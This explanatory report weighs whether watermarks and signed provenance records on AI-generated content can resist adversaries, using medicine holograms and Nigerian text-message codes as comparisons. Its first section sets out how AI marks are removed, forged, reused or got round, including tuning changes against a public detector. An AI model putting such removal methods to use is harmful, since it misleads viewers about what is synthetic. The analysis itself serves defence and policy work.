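# Can watermarks and provenance records on AI output withstand determined adversaries?

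## What a mark of origin can prove, and how it can be defeated

A mark of origin shows where a product or file came from. Drug makers mark medicine boxes with holograms and with serial numbers that pharmacists scan, to keep counterfeits away from patients. AI companies now mark the pictures, sound, video and text their systems produce so that people can tell this synthetic content from photographs, recordings and human writing. These marks are usually a signal hidden in the content or a signed record that accompanies the file.

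Since August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable way, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technology allows. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

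People often expect more of these methods than they can deliver. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, found general confusion about what the methods are for and where they fail. Microsoft helped found the group behind the main standard for signed records, so its preference for that method needs some caution, but the study openly discusses the weaknesses of all the methods.

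### Kinds of mark

People can read visible labels without software. The European Commission's code calls for signatories who publish deepfakes to show an icon built around the capital letters "AI", or an equivalent label. Such labels are useful when people are honest, but they are weak against deception because a novice can erase one or add a false one. Young and colleagues report that in March 2025 people found Google's Gemini was good at erasing visible marks from images, and that in October tools for removing the marks from OpenAI's Sora 2 videos spread widely online.

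A watermark on AI output is a signal hidden in the output itself. Software makes small changes to pixels or sound samples, or steers a language model's choice of words, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern, usually with a secret key. Google's SynthID works this way. Because the signal is part of the output, it can survive copying and format changes that would strip anything stored alongside it. Detection is statistical, so a detector will miss some marked files and flag some unmarked ones. A watermark holds little data, often just an ID number that points to a fuller database entry.

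A provenance record travels with the file and lists who or what made it and how it has changed. Under C2PA, the industry standard (known publicly as Content Credentials), software computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if any part of the file does. It then signs the hash and the record's statements with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the signer's public certificate. This check gives an exact answer, unlike a watermark detector, which gives a probable one. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and recompressing a picture changes its hash, so it no longer matches the signed one even if no viewer could see a difference.

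*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature certifies only that a particular key signed the provenance record and that nobody has changed the record since. It does not certify that the statements in the record are true. A signer who enters "taken with a camera" for an AI picture still gets a valid signature, so the viewer has to decide how far to trust the signer.

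Makers can also keep their own records of output without adding anything to the file. A log stores the output word for word. A fingerprint is a short description computed from a picture or recording that stays roughly the same after small edits, so a later copy can be matched against a database. Nobody can strip these records from a file, because they aren't in it. But they take up storage and reduce privacy, and two different pictures can share a fingerprint. The European Commission's code treats logs and fingerprints as optional measures that do not meet the legal standard alone.

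Forensic detection software searches for traces that generation or editing leaves by accident, so it needs no mark or stored copy. The code's drafters did not consider this method mature enough to rely on.

In practice, companies combine methods. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes watermarks in generated text and signed records on generated files where the format supports them. Loose text, such as a passage copied from a chat window, cannot carry a signed record, so the watermark is its only mark of origin.

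### The direction of a mark

An authenticity mark is meant to show that content is genuine, while a synthetic-content mark is meant to show that an AI made or altered it. NIST, the US standards institute, lists authenticating content and labelling synthetic content as separate tasks. The distinction matters because an adversary wants to forge the first kind of mark and remove the second.

Removing a mark of origin is usually easier than forging one, because there are many ways to damage a signal and only a few ways to produce a convincing one without the key. Someone who wants an AI picture to pass as a photograph needs to remove its mark. By contrast, if every genuine box of a product carries a hologram, a counterfeiter has to imitate it on each fake box, and a poor copy may give the whole batch away.

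A missing mark means different things in different systems. A box without a hologram is suspect if all genuine boxes have one and the buyer knows it. A picture without a synthetic-content mark may be a photograph, the output of a generator that adds no marks, or a marked picture whose mark someone has removed. If half of all AI pictures carry a watermark and the detector finds 95% of those, it will miss 52.5% of AI pictures. Nearly all photographs will also test negative, so a negative result only cuts the odds that a picture is AI-made by about half. An editor who thought the odds were even beforehand should still put the chance of an AI picture at roughly one in three.

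A signed record can serve as an authenticity mark when it comes from a camera and, in the same format, as a synthetic-content mark when it comes from an image generator. As cameras with signing become common, authenticity marks could harm people who lack such cameras. Young and colleagues expect that viewers may grow sceptical of anything without a record, and they mention citizens who film human rights abuses without provenance tools.

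### Four ways to defeat a scheme

**Removal** destroys the mark but keeps the content usable, as when someone crops a picture to cut out a logo in the corner. Researchers describe watermark removal as a search. Let *D* be a detector that returns 1 for marked and 0 for unmarked, and let *x* be a marked picture. The attacker looks for a change δ, too small for a viewer to mind, such that *D*(*x* + δ) = 0.

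That definition, which *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) uses in substance, may be too easy for an attacker to meet. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that someone who strips the watermark from a fake political image wants deniability, and loses it if the removal leaves traces. In tests on six removal attacks, detectors trained separately on each one recognised its output at least 99% of the time, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. This is an obstacle for the attacker, but each detector was trained on the output of the tool it was meant to detect, and a new tool might leave different traces.

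**Forgery** means producing a mark without the right to do so, as when a printer makes counterfeit hologram stickers. In the notation above, the forger starts with an unmarked picture *y* and looks for a small δ such that *D*(*y* + δ) = 1. Signed records resist this well because nobody can produce the signature without the private key, although an adversary can steal a key or obtain a certificate under a misleading name. Watermarks are easier to forge. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues forged image watermarks from a single marked picture, without any knowledge of the system that made the mark (*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, 2025).

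**Reuse** puts a genuine mark on the wrong thing, as when someone refills an empty medicine bottle that still has its label. A modern version is to display an AI picture on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its photographs. The photograph then carries an accurate record that a camera took it. For watermarks, reuse is harder to distinguish from forgery. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that transfers the signal from one marked image onto any clean image, in effect reusing the mark.

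An adversary can leave the mark alone and **deceive or bypass whoever checks it**. A fake medicine box can carry a "verification" telephone number that rings in the counterfeiter's own office. For files, Young and colleagues describe malicious software on a user's device that changes the reply from an honest checking service, and attacks that overload the service just before a disinformation campaign. Often the adversary doesn't need to deceive anyone, because nobody checks the mark.

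Attackers can also forge or reuse the marks that identify synthetic content, which can lead people to dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated. In one scenario from the Microsoft study, an attacker opens a real photograph in an AI editing tool and uses its "fill" or "erase" function on an insignificant patch. The tool then signs the file with an accurate statement that AI modified part of it. A website that reads only the watermark may display the whole picture as AI-generated. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key or break a watermark. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit mattered. This helps only people who look past the label and open the details.

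### Levels of adversary

| Who | What they spend | What they can test | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (accidental loss) | Nothing | Nothing | A website recompresses a picture or discards its record |
| Casual user | Minutes and a free tool | How the result looks | Screenshot, crop, online remover |
| Determined individual | Days or weeks, a good computer | A public detector, as often as it allows; similar models run at home | Small changes tuned until the detector gives way |
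| Organised group or state | Paid staff and a large budget | Detector access through many accounts, or a stolen detector | Theft of signing keys, attacks on the maker's servers |

Under the European Commission's code, marks must survive ordinary handling, including compression, cropping, translation of text and even printing and scanning. Companies must separately assess how well marks resist malicious copying, removal and modification, and they choose which attacks count as plausible threats.

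For a determined individual, the chance to test matters more than money. If anyone can query a detector, an attacker can change the picture a little, query again, and keep whatever brought the result closer to "unmarked". Each query reveals more if the detector returns a confidence score instead of a yes or no. Young and colleagues therefore want safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys in place before a company opens its watermark detector to the public. The code, however, requires public detection tools wherever the general public may see the content. It does let companies restrict detectors for loose text, and it encourages limits on the rate of queries.

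An outsider without an oracle still has a good deal to work with. The threat model in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* assumes that the attacker has no access to the generator's internal files and doesn't know the watermarking method. It also assumes that the attacker has a substitute model, on which to calculate which changes are likely to work, and some watermarked images to study, which anyone who uses the generator can collect.

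At the top level, the Microsoft study predicts that states and organised criminals will be able to remove or undermine signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, including the best current versions. Once a skilled person publishes a removal tool, casual users can download it and do the same, so a scheme that only experts can break may not stay that way for long. Similarly, a counterfeiting gang that learns to copy one hologram can spread the cost over thousands of boxes.

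### False alarms

Even without an adversary, a detector can wrongly flag a file as watermarked, and the share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare watermarked files are. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 files carry a watermark, and a detector finds 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one unmarked file in a thousand. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 marked files and 990 of the 990,000 unmarked ones, so about 9.4% of its 10,490 flags are false.

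In general, if *p* is the share of files with a mark, *T* the share of those that the detector finds and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If only one file in a thousand carries a mark, the same detector produces 950 true flags and 999 false ones, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Removing marks also makes the remaining flags less reliable. If adversaries strip the marks from half of the marked files in the 1% case, the detector correctly flags 4,750 files and wrongly flags 995. The false share of flags rises to about 17%, even though the detector has not changed.

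The European Commission's code asks companies to demonstrate "low error rates" but gives no figure. The figure is likely to matter a great deal to anyone who scans a whole platform. Suppose the forensic detectors in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* were run on a million files, 1% of which had passed through a removal tool. At a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, they would give 9,900 true flags and 9,900 false ones. If a newsroom instead tested a batch of doubtful pictures, half of which had been through such a tool, 99 flags in 100 would be right.

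## Holograms on medicine boxes, from the 1980s to now

A hologram on a medicine box is an authenticity mark that a buyer checks by eye, without software or a secret key. The image changes when tilted, and ordinary printing equipment cannot reproduce that change. Drug makers began to use holograms at the end of the 1980s. By about 2000, counterfeiters in South-East Asia were making fake ones.

### How an embossed hologram works

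A hologram is a recording of the light that an object scatters. The maker splits a laser beam in two, points one half at the artwork, and lets the scattered light meet the other half on a light-sensitive plate. Where the beams overlap, they form light and dark stripes about a thousandth of a millimetre apart, and developing the plate turns the stripes into ridges and grooves. The maker then grows a layer of nickel on the plate and peels it off to use as a stamp. A press uses the stamp to emboss the ridges into rolls of plastic film, and a thin coat of aluminium makes the film reflective. Science Times (2024) traces the use of holograms against forgery to the discovery that people could copy a recording mechanically, by pressing it into another material.

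The ridges send each colour of light off in a different direction. When light arrives straight on, the angle θ at which a colour of wavelength λ leaves satisfies

sin θ = λ / *d*,

where *d* is the distance between ridges. If *d* is 1,000 nanometres, blue light (450 nanometres) leaves at about 27° and red light (650 nanometres) at about 41°. Someone who tilts the label therefore sees the colours shift, and a label with several sets of ridges can show different pictures at different angles. Early holograms needed a laser for viewing, but in 1968 Stephen Benton at Polaroid invented a type that works in white light, which made holograms practical for labels.

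Colour printers, scanners and cameras cannot reproduce a hologram, according to EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office. A scanner records the label from one angle, and a printer reproduces it in ink that looks much the same from every angle. A forger needs either a laser laboratory to make a new master or access to a genuine label's ridges to take a mould. The master is expensive, but each label pressed from it costs very little.

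### From payment cards to medicine

Card companies began putting holograms on payment cards in the early 1980s, and the dove on credit cards probably became the best-known example. In 1989, Glaxo sealed packs of Zantac, an ulcer drug, with a tamper-evident hologram, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Employing holograms in the front line of the anti-counterfeiting battle*. The International Hologram Manufacturers Association supplied that article, so it presents the industry's side. Malaysia later required a numbered label built around a hologram on every registered medicine.

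By 2007 companies were also putting holograms on software, music, sports memorabilia and alcohol. The blog Boing Boing (2007) repeated another source's estimate that criminals could set up a hologram-copying laboratory for $2,500, because wide use had pushed costs down. The post added that if companies stopped using holograms, buyers would take their genuine goods for fakes.

### The fake artesunate investigation

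Artesunate is a malaria drug that Chinese scientists developed from the plant compound artemisinin. Guilin Pharmaceutical, a manufacturer in southern China, put a hologram on its blister packs that showed a river inside a ring of coloured blocks. From 1998, fake versions spread through mainland South-East Asia, and the counterfeiters copied only Guilin's brand. In May 2005, WHO officials, doctors and scientists met Interpol in Manila and agreed to trace the source of the fakes.

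*A Collaborative Epidemiological Investigation into the Criminal Fake Artesunate Trade* (Newton, Fernández and colleagues, 2008) reports the results for 391 genuine and fake packs collected between 1999 and 2006 in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Thai border area. The team examined the packaging under a hand lens, a microscope and ultraviolet light, and Guilin told them which batch numbers were genuine. Laboratories then measured the tablets' drug content. For a smaller set of samples, other specialists identified minerals and pollen grains in the tablets, and no laboratory knew the others' results.

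Inspecting the packaging identified 195 fakes, and chemical tests confirmed every one. The fake tablets contained 0 to 12 mg of artesunate, compared with about 50 mg in a genuine tablet. Many contained other drugs, such as paracetamol or antibiotics. The fakes made up half of all the samples and 61% of the 321 labelled as Guilin's.

Those shares do not show how common fakes were in the market, because the team collected many of the packs because they were easy to get or someone had asked for a test. *A stratified random survey of the proportion of poor quality oral artesunate* gives a better idea of what shoppers faced in Laos in 2003. Mystery shoppers visited 180 outlets, found artesunate in 25, and were sold fakes at 22 of them. The sample is small, but even the low end of the margin of error puts the share of outlets selling fakes at 68%.

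Newton and colleagues counted 16 types of fake packaging by early 2007. Going by the dates on the packs, which could be false, the counterfeiters started in 1996 without imitating the hologram, added stickers in 1998 and used embossed holograms in 2000. One early sticker was rainbow foil with a deeply etched image. Type 3 was a simple flat hologram in two colours, one much brighter than the other. Type 4 looked very like the genuine hologram, but a different optical method made it brighter, and its ring seemed to move when the viewer tilted it up and down instead of from side to side.

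Later copies included features that few buyers knew existed. The best copies had "Guilin Pharma" in microscopic letters under the river and a registration code, X-52, that showed only under ultraviolet light. In 2006 fakes appeared with the gold foil and registration number that Guilin used on packs for Myanmar. Counterfeiters could also copy the bar code, because it was the same on every box, and the bar codes on all seven fakes that the team scanned read correctly.

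Even so, the blocks in the outer ring were out of line on every fake hologram. Some fakes had misspellings, such as "Tabtle" for "Tablet", or lettering that was blurred because the counterfeiters had used silkscreen where Guilin used offset printing. Some confidential features never appeared on the fakes. Newton and colleagues suggest that the counterfeiters found these features too expensive to copy or did not know about them.

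The improvement occurred in only one branch of the trade. In the western part of the region, around Myanmar, 73% of fake packs had embossed holograms. In the east, around Vietnam and Cambodia, only 11% did, and the rest had stickers, which did not improve over the years. Yet 79% of the Guilin-labelled samples from the east were fake, compared with 41% in the west. The comparison is rough because the sampling was uneven, but it suggests that a crude sticker was good enough to sell fake medicine in quantity.

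Pollen from northern trees such as walnut, along with a type of calcite mined near the Vietnamese border, pointed investigators to southern China as the source of the fakes. The holograms did not lead them to the factories, but flaws in the holograms helped sort the fakes into groups. The rings were misaligned in a similar way, which suggested similar machines, and the types were distributed differently, which suggested two separate trade routes.

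Interpol took the evidence to Beijing in March 2006, and Chinese police arrested an alleged dealer and his supplier. They alleged that the dealer had bought 240,000 fake blister packs and sold 216,000 near the Myanmar border, and they seized the other 24,000. Guilin exported 272,000 genuine packs to Myanmar and Thailand in roughly the same period, so fakes made up about 47% of the known trade. The fake hologram on the seized packs closely matched the type with the ultraviolet code but lacked the code. Presumably the same people made both types and found that they could sell packs without the code.

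### How buyers and health workers used the hologram

The fakes also deceived trained staff. *Manslaughter by Fake Artesunate in Asia* (Newton, McGready and colleagues, 2006) describes a 23-year-old man who came to a rural hospital in eastern Myanmar with malaria in February 2005. The hospital gave him the right dose of artesunate according to the label, but he fell into a coma and died. None of 600 similar patients in the area had died on such treatment. Staff then had the tablets tested. They were mostly paracetamol, with about a fifth of the proper dose of artesunate, and the pack had a fake hologram. The hospital had bought a large stock in good faith, and all of it was fake. The local village committee collected all the artesunate it could find in the shops, genuine and fake, and burned it in public.

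A case from Cameroon suggests that some counterfeiters expected buyers to check only that a pack had a hologram. The manufacturer Mekophar had added a hologram to its artesunate packs in response to fakes. *Poor quality vital anti-malarials in Africa* reports that fake Mekophar packs researchers collected in Cameroon in 2007 had a hologram that did not resemble any Mekophar used.

People seem to pay little attention to the parts of a pack that could show its origin. In *Combatting Substandard and Falsified Medicines*, only 30.6% of 320 participants correctly identified counterfeit medicines. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they scored 4.5 for checking the production or expiry date, but only 1.7 for the bar code and 1.6 for the batch number. A counterfeiter can print any expiry date, so the information people check most doesn't help them spot fakes.

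### Can people tell a real security feature from a poor copy?

Much of the experimental evidence comes from banknotes, which use the same kinds of hologram. *Visual Assessment of Holograms* (Collins, 1986) tested designs that the US Treasury was considering. Thirty employees of the bureau that prints US banknotes each examined 66 notes and judged whether the hologram was genuine. Some notes were crumpled or laundered, and six had crude counterfeit holograms in gold instead of silver. Half of the notes had a hologram that belonged on a different denomination.

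Observers accepted 92% of the pristine notes with the right hologram and 28% of the notes with a counterfeit of it. Crumpling a note once cut acceptance of real holograms to 55%, and crumpling it four times cut it to 31%, about the same as for a gold-coloured fake. Medicine packs get less handling than banknotes, so wear matters less for them. But unlike shoppers, the observers knew that some notes were counterfeit and took 40 minutes or more over the set.

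More recent work has used real counterfeits. In *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication*, participants rejected only 65.4% of counterfeit notes that police had taken out of circulation. Eye-tracking showed that they looked first at the portrait and then, with a weak preference, at the area of the hologram. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* found that members of the public did well above chance after seeing a note for half a second, although most thought they were guessing. Giving them ten seconds did not help, but experts did much better.

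The two studies differ on how useful a first impression is. In the second, members of the public judged notes by their general look and did better than chance. The first links good performance to deliberately checking the features that are hard to copy, which requires knowing where they are and what they should show, and few people do. Mitchell's *Banknote Security* cites a Dutch central bank survey in which 75% of people knew that euro notes had a watermark but only 5% knew what picture it showed. In 2020 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, reported a marked increase in counterfeits whose makers had not tried to imitate the security features.

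People also judge authenticity by signs that have nothing to do with security. In *Does Banknote Quality Affect Counterfeit Detection?*, a study in Germany and the Netherlands, participants mistook 14.7% of genuine notes that looked brand new for counterfeits, compared with 6.5% of genuine notes overall.

These rates roughly show how much a careful look could help a buyer of artesunate. Suppose 47% of packs are fake, as in the trade that the Chinese police uncovered, and a buyer rejects 65.4% of the fakes and 6.5% of the genuine packs. Of every 100 packs, the buyer accepts about 16 fakes and 50 genuine ones, so about a quarter of the accepted packs are still fake. If every fake has a hologram, checking only that one is present doesn't help the buyer.

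### The WHO-backed assessment and the manufacturers' reply

In 2007 IMPACT, a WHO-backed task force, discussed technology against fake medicines at a meeting. *UN meeting enlists technology in war on multi-billion-dollar counterfeit medicine market* (UN News, 2007) listed holograms among the tools that were simple and cheap but relatively easy to copy. Later that year IMPACT approved a fuller assessment, reprinted in its *The Handbook*. A drug industry representative wrote the assessment, and IMPACT's documents did not bind WHO, so it shows what regulators and manufacturers could agree on rather than formal WHO policy.

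The assessment lists more disadvantages of visible features than advantages. They let users check a pack themselves and may deter counterfeiters. But users need education, counterfeiters can often mimic a feature well enough to confuse the average person, and criminals can refill genuine packs or reuse their labels. A hologram also doesn't show whether the tablets inside are genuine. Visible features "may give false assurance", according to the assessment, and the more widely companies use one technology, the more counterfeiters gain by defeating it. IMPACT recommended building holograms into seals that break when someone opens the pack.

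The hologram makers accept much of this. Their article in Healthcare Packaging concedes that "anything can be counterfeited" but argues that the quality of the copy is what counts. Criminals who can copy a box almost perfectly usually copy the hologram less well, so checking the hologram is the quickest way for a trained inspector to spot a fake. The association calls artesunate a "classic example of how not to manage" a hologram. Guilin's design was fairly simple, the company had not changed it for years, and nobody had paid enough attention to how people in the region bought medicine. The article adds that most buyers saw a hologram and assumed the medicine was genuine.

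The investigation supports the claim about inspectors, since experts identified all 195 fakes from the packaging. *Quality of Artemisinin-Based Combination Formulations for Malaria Treatment* reports that a missing hologram also helped researchers identify fake malaria tablets in Nigeria. But the argument depends on having inspectors, and Newton and colleagues noted that about 30% of drug regulators had no capacity or barely functioned. Inspectors also need a genuine pack for comparison. After a police operation in South-East Asia in 2009, one forensic network could not reach a firm conclusion on 38 of the 53 packaged samples it received, because it had trouble getting genuine packaging from the manufacturers.

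Changing the design regularly, as the association advises, would have forced the counterfeiters to start again. But shopkeepers and patients would have had to learn each new design while old and new packs were on sale together. Frequent changes therefore help inspectors with up-to-date reference samples more than they help buyers.

### Holograms in current use

Manufacturers still use holograms on medicines, usually together with a code. The chairman of the International Optical Technologies Association gives several examples in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Manufacturer. In China, Gilead seals packs of its hepatitis drug Epclusa with a colour-shifting hologram that splits into an X when someone removes the label, and buyers can scan a QR code next to it with a phone. In Japan, Chugai adds tamper-proof tape and holograms to the serialised code that the law requires. These designs make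 labels harder to reuse than plain stickers.

The article describes Malaysia's labelling programme, now about 20 years old, as one of the most effective in the world. The hologram makers credit it with a significant increase in seizures of illegal medicines. Both judgements come from the industry that sells the labels. The increase could also have come from the training Malaysia gave its inspectors, or from the rule that every registered medicine must have the label.

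WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) estimates that at least one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified. That figure includes badly made drugs from legitimate factories and does not count packs with fake holograms separately, so it does not show whether holograms reduce counterfeiting.

Newer holograms are designed to be easier for buyers to check. Toppan, a Japanese printing company, sells one that looks cloudy in daylight and shows the word "GENUINE" in two colours under a phone's torch. Buyers no longer have to remember what the picture should look like, but they do have to know to shine a torch on it.

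## Scratch-off codes checked by text message, from 2007

A scratch-off code lets the buyer check a pack against a database instead of judging a hologram by eye. Each pack has its own number under an opaque coating. The buyer scratches off the coating, texts the number and receives a reply about whether the pack is genuine. This works with any phone that can send a text.

*How Nigeria partners with tech companies to outwit drug counterfeiters* (Rotinwa, 2018) credits mPedigree, founded by a Ghanaian entrepreneur, with pioneering the method in Africa in 2007. PharmaSecure began in India in 2009, and Sproxil in Nigeria in 2010. According to *The Fight Against Fake Drugs* (Rosenberg, 2014), Sproxil's founder, Ashifi Gogo, first designed bar codes that let shoppers check whether produce was organic. The idea won awards, but nobody bought it because shoppers already trusted the shop. Gogo then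 looked for markets where shoppers did not trust the shops.

### One pack, from the label to the reply

The service company generates a batch of numbers, often 12 digits long, and stores them with details of the product, such as its maker and expiry date. The numbers must be unpredictable so that a counterfeiter can't work out new ones from those already read. The company prints each number on a label under a scratch-off coating, and the drug maker sticks the labels on its packs.

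The buyer scratches the panel and texts the code to a short telephone number on the pack (38353 for Sproxil in Nigeria). If the code is on record and unused, the server replies that the product is genuine and marks the code as used. If the code is not on record, the server sends a warning. A second text with the same code should also bring a warning, since the same code on two packs means that at least one is a copy.

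The coating hides the code from anyone who handles the pack before the buyer, and an intact panel suggests that nobody has read it. Every box of Guilin's malaria drug had the same bar code, so counterfeiters needed to copy it only once. A counterfeiter who copies a pack with a scratch code gets only one code, which is valid for one check.

Because the answers come from a database, a manufacturer can change them after the packs have left the factory. Rosenberg describes the theft of 3,000 doses of the malaria drug Lonart DS on their way to shops in Nigeria. The maker had Sproxil's system answer those codes with a message that the medicine was stolen and a request to call in. Within three days, the maker's investigators had used the calls and texts to trace the wholesaler and pharmacies that handled the stolen packs, and the company recovered some of the medicine.

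Nigeria's drug regulator, NAFDAC, specifies what the replies should say in its *Guidelines for Procurement and the Management of the Mobile Authentication Service (MAS)* (2018). A "genuine" reply must give the product's name, registration number, batch number and expiry date, plus a helpline. Without those details, a code from a pack of cheap antibiotics could be used to pass off a different product as genuine. An unknown code should bring the reply "Product not verifiable" and a request to call the contact centre, while a mistyped code should bring "INCORRECT PIN" and an invitation to try again. But the server can't always distinguish a mistyped code from an invented one, because neither is in the database, so the buyer of a fake may first get a message suggesting that they mistyped the code.

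### How Nigeria adopted the codes

In November 2008, Nigerian children began to die after taking My Pikin, a teething syrup that contained an industrial solvent instead of glycerine. It killed 84 children. In February 2010, NAFDAC and the distributor Biofem began testing Sproxil's scratch-off codes on Glucophage, a Merck diabetes drug that counterfeiters had copied the year before. Taylor (2010) reported in *NAFDAC launches mobile anti-counterfeiting service* that patients could text the codes for free.

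Each carton held six blister packs, each with its own scratch label, so someone who bought a single pack could still check it. Biofem had coded more than 800,000 packages when Healthcare Packaging published *Mobile technology provides valuable anti-counterfeit tool*, in which Biofem's managing director credited the labels with identifying products that "fakers" had compromised. According to Rosenberg, sales rose by 10% during the three-month pilot. The increase made the labels attractive to manufacturers, but it doesn't show how many fakes remained on sale.

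In January 2012, NAFDAC extended the scheme to all malaria drugs and antibiotics imported into Nigeria or made there. By 2018 it had approved five service companies. From January 2019, manufacturers had to show that they had signed up with one of them before renewing a licence for a listed medicine. NAFDAC required the label only on the outer pack, so a buyer of one strip from an opened box no longer had a code to check.

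Buyers in Nigeria pay nothing to check a code. The manufacturer pays for the labels, and each service company pays NAFDAC 250,000 naira a year and finances its own publicity. Free texts depend on agreements with the phone companies, which Gogo said could take a year to arrange. NAFDAC's spokesman told Rotinwa that covering every medicine would cost manufacturers too much. A pharmacist at Greenlife, which makes Lonart, agreed, saying the company would not want to spend so much on products that barely covered their costs.

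NAFDAC calls the scheme a success. Its spokesman said that counterfeits had fallen from 19.6% of malaria drugs in 2012 to 3.5% in 2015. The director-general at the time gave part of the credit to other measures, such as handheld scanners at ports that identify a drug chemically. The 2012 figure is also in some doubt. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* (Gabel, Lächele et al., 2024) lists eleven laboratory studies of Nigerian medicines published since 2001, none of which found that more than 4% of samples lacked the stated drug. The 19.6% may include badly made medicines from legitimate factories, which a scratch code cannot detect.

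### The security in numbers

There are a trillion possible 12-digit codes. Suppose the database holds 100 million unused ones. The chance that an invented code is valid is then

100,000,000 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

A counterfeiter could instead text guesses to the service until one worked, which would take about 10,000 messages. But confirming a code also uses it up, so any code found this way would no longer work. A public watermark detector lacks this protection, because a picture that passes the test can still be used afterwards.

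Counterfeiters do better by copying genuine codes than by guessing them. Someone who buys a genuine pack can scratch the panel and read the code without texting it, so the code stays unused. Suppose a counterfeiter prints one such code on 1,000 fake packs and 1% of buyers check. The first of about ten checks passes and the rest raise an alarm. If each fake pack carries a different unused genuine code, all ten checks pass.

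A counterfeiter can do nearly as well with far fewer codes. If *k* unused codes are spread evenly over 1,000 packs, and each buyer checks with probability *c*, the expected number of checks that pass is

*k* × (1 − (1 − *c*)^(1000/*k*)).

| Unused codes on 1,000 fake packs | If 1% of buyers check | If 30% of buyers check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 passes, 9 alarms | 1 passes, 299 alarms |
| 10 | 6 pass, 4 alarms | 10 pass, 290 alarms |
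| 100 | 9 or 10 pass, alarms unlikely | 97 pass, 203 alarms |
| 1,000 | 10 pass, no alarms | 300 pass, no alarms |

If 1% of buyers check, spreading 100 genuine codes over 1,000 fake packs sets off 0.4 alarms on average, and more often than not it sets off none. To get the codes, the counterfeiter would have to buy 100 genuine packs or find 100 discarded ones with the panel intact. Discarded packs like that should be plentiful where few people check. If 30% of buyers check, the same 1,000 fake packs set off about 200 alarms, so the strength of the scheme depends on how many buyers check as well as on the length of the code.

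An alarm can be useful even if the buyer does nothing about it, because the service companies log every text and look for suspicious patterns. The same code arriving from several towns would be an obvious example. NAFDAC requires the companies to give it the locations of possible counterfeits.

All of this assumes that the server rejects used codes. Sproxil's managing director told Rotinwa that it was "simply impossible to clone a used PIN" and get a genuine response. Gabel and colleagues tested this across the Nigerian services by sending 16 codes a second time. Eight texts got the correct reply, "PIN used", four got the original message that the product was genuine, and four got no answer within five minutes. The sample is small, but a service that keeps accepting a used code lets a counterfeiter print that code on every pack. It would also make testing guessed codes by text profitable.

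### How counterfeiters get round the codes

The simplest method is a fake label with an invented code. Rosenberg reported in 2014 that counterfeiters had put fake verification labels on products. Texting the code would expose such a label, but the label may reassure buyers who see a scratch panel and don't check the code, much as the wrong hologram on fake Mekophar packs in Cameroon may have done.

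There is less evidence about copied and harvested codes. AlpVision's *Scratch Off Codes* explains that the system accepts a counterfeit that carries an unused code. AlpVision sells a rival technology and gives no example, but this weakness follows from the way the system works. How often counterfeiters have exploited it remains unclear.

A counterfeiter who refills a genuine pack doesn't need to print anything. If the original buyer never scratched the panel, the code will pass and bring up the right product name and batch number. *Combating Falsified Medicines in Africa through Digital Artefacts* (2016), from the Delivering Digital Drugs research project at the London School of Economics, points out that a code tracks the original pack and not the drug inside. It mentions cases of people diluting liquid medicines or substituting other drugs at the point of dispensing, but none involving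 a pack with a scratch code.

A counterfeiter can also replace the checking service by printing a different telephone number on the fake label. That number answers every text by saying the product is authentic, so the counterfeiter doesn't need a stolen code. The buyers most at risk are those careful enough to check. AlpVision states that such cases "have been reported" but names no country, product or date. Without a police report, a regulator's warning or a victim's account to support it, the claim shows that the attack is possible but is little evidence about whether it is common.

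Rosenberg suggests that fake checking numbers might be rare in Nigeria because the real services have free short numbers, and counterfeiters "aren't going to sign any deals with phone companies". That protects buyers who know that the text should be free, or who know the approved numbers. Others might well text an ordinary mobile number printed on the box. An unfamiliar service wouldn't necessarily look odd, either. Gabel and colleagues bought one pack with a code from Chekkit, a company missing from NAFDAC's approved list, and the medicine inside met the required standard.

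### An independent test of the Nigerian scheme

In 2021 and 2022, Gabel and colleagues bought 260 samples of 13 common medicines from 62 sources in two Nigerian states. The sources ranged from licensed wholesalers to large open drug markets. The team analysed the tablets and injections in a laboratory in Germany and, in 2023, had someone text the codes from a phone in Nigeria.

NAFDAC's rules covered six of the medicines, but only 38 of the 131 samples of those six (29%) had a code. Codes appeared on 36 of the 67 imported samples but only 2 of the 64 made in Nigeria. The team found no codes on chloroquine, cotrimoxazole or metronidazole, which are all cheap and widely used.

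Nine samples in the study were falsified or probably falsified, and none of them had a code. Eight of the nine were chloroquine, cotrimoxazole or metronidazole. Genuine packs of those medicines had no codes either, so buyers could not have taken a missing code as a warning. Counterfeiters could avoid the scheme without defeating the codes, by selling fakes of medicines whose makers had never applied them.

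Where codes existed, the service mostly worked. Of the 45 codes that the team texted, 43 got a reply, in 38 seconds on average. One reply correctly warned that the medicine had expired, and the other 42 confirmed that the product was genuine. But no reply contained all the details that NAFDAC requires, and 21 contained only a confirmation that the product was genuine. Three replies gave the wrong name. They identified an antibiotic, a diabetes drug and an antifungal from one Indian manufacturer as "Triclav Syrup", which would have given a careful buyer good reason to reject a genuine medicine.

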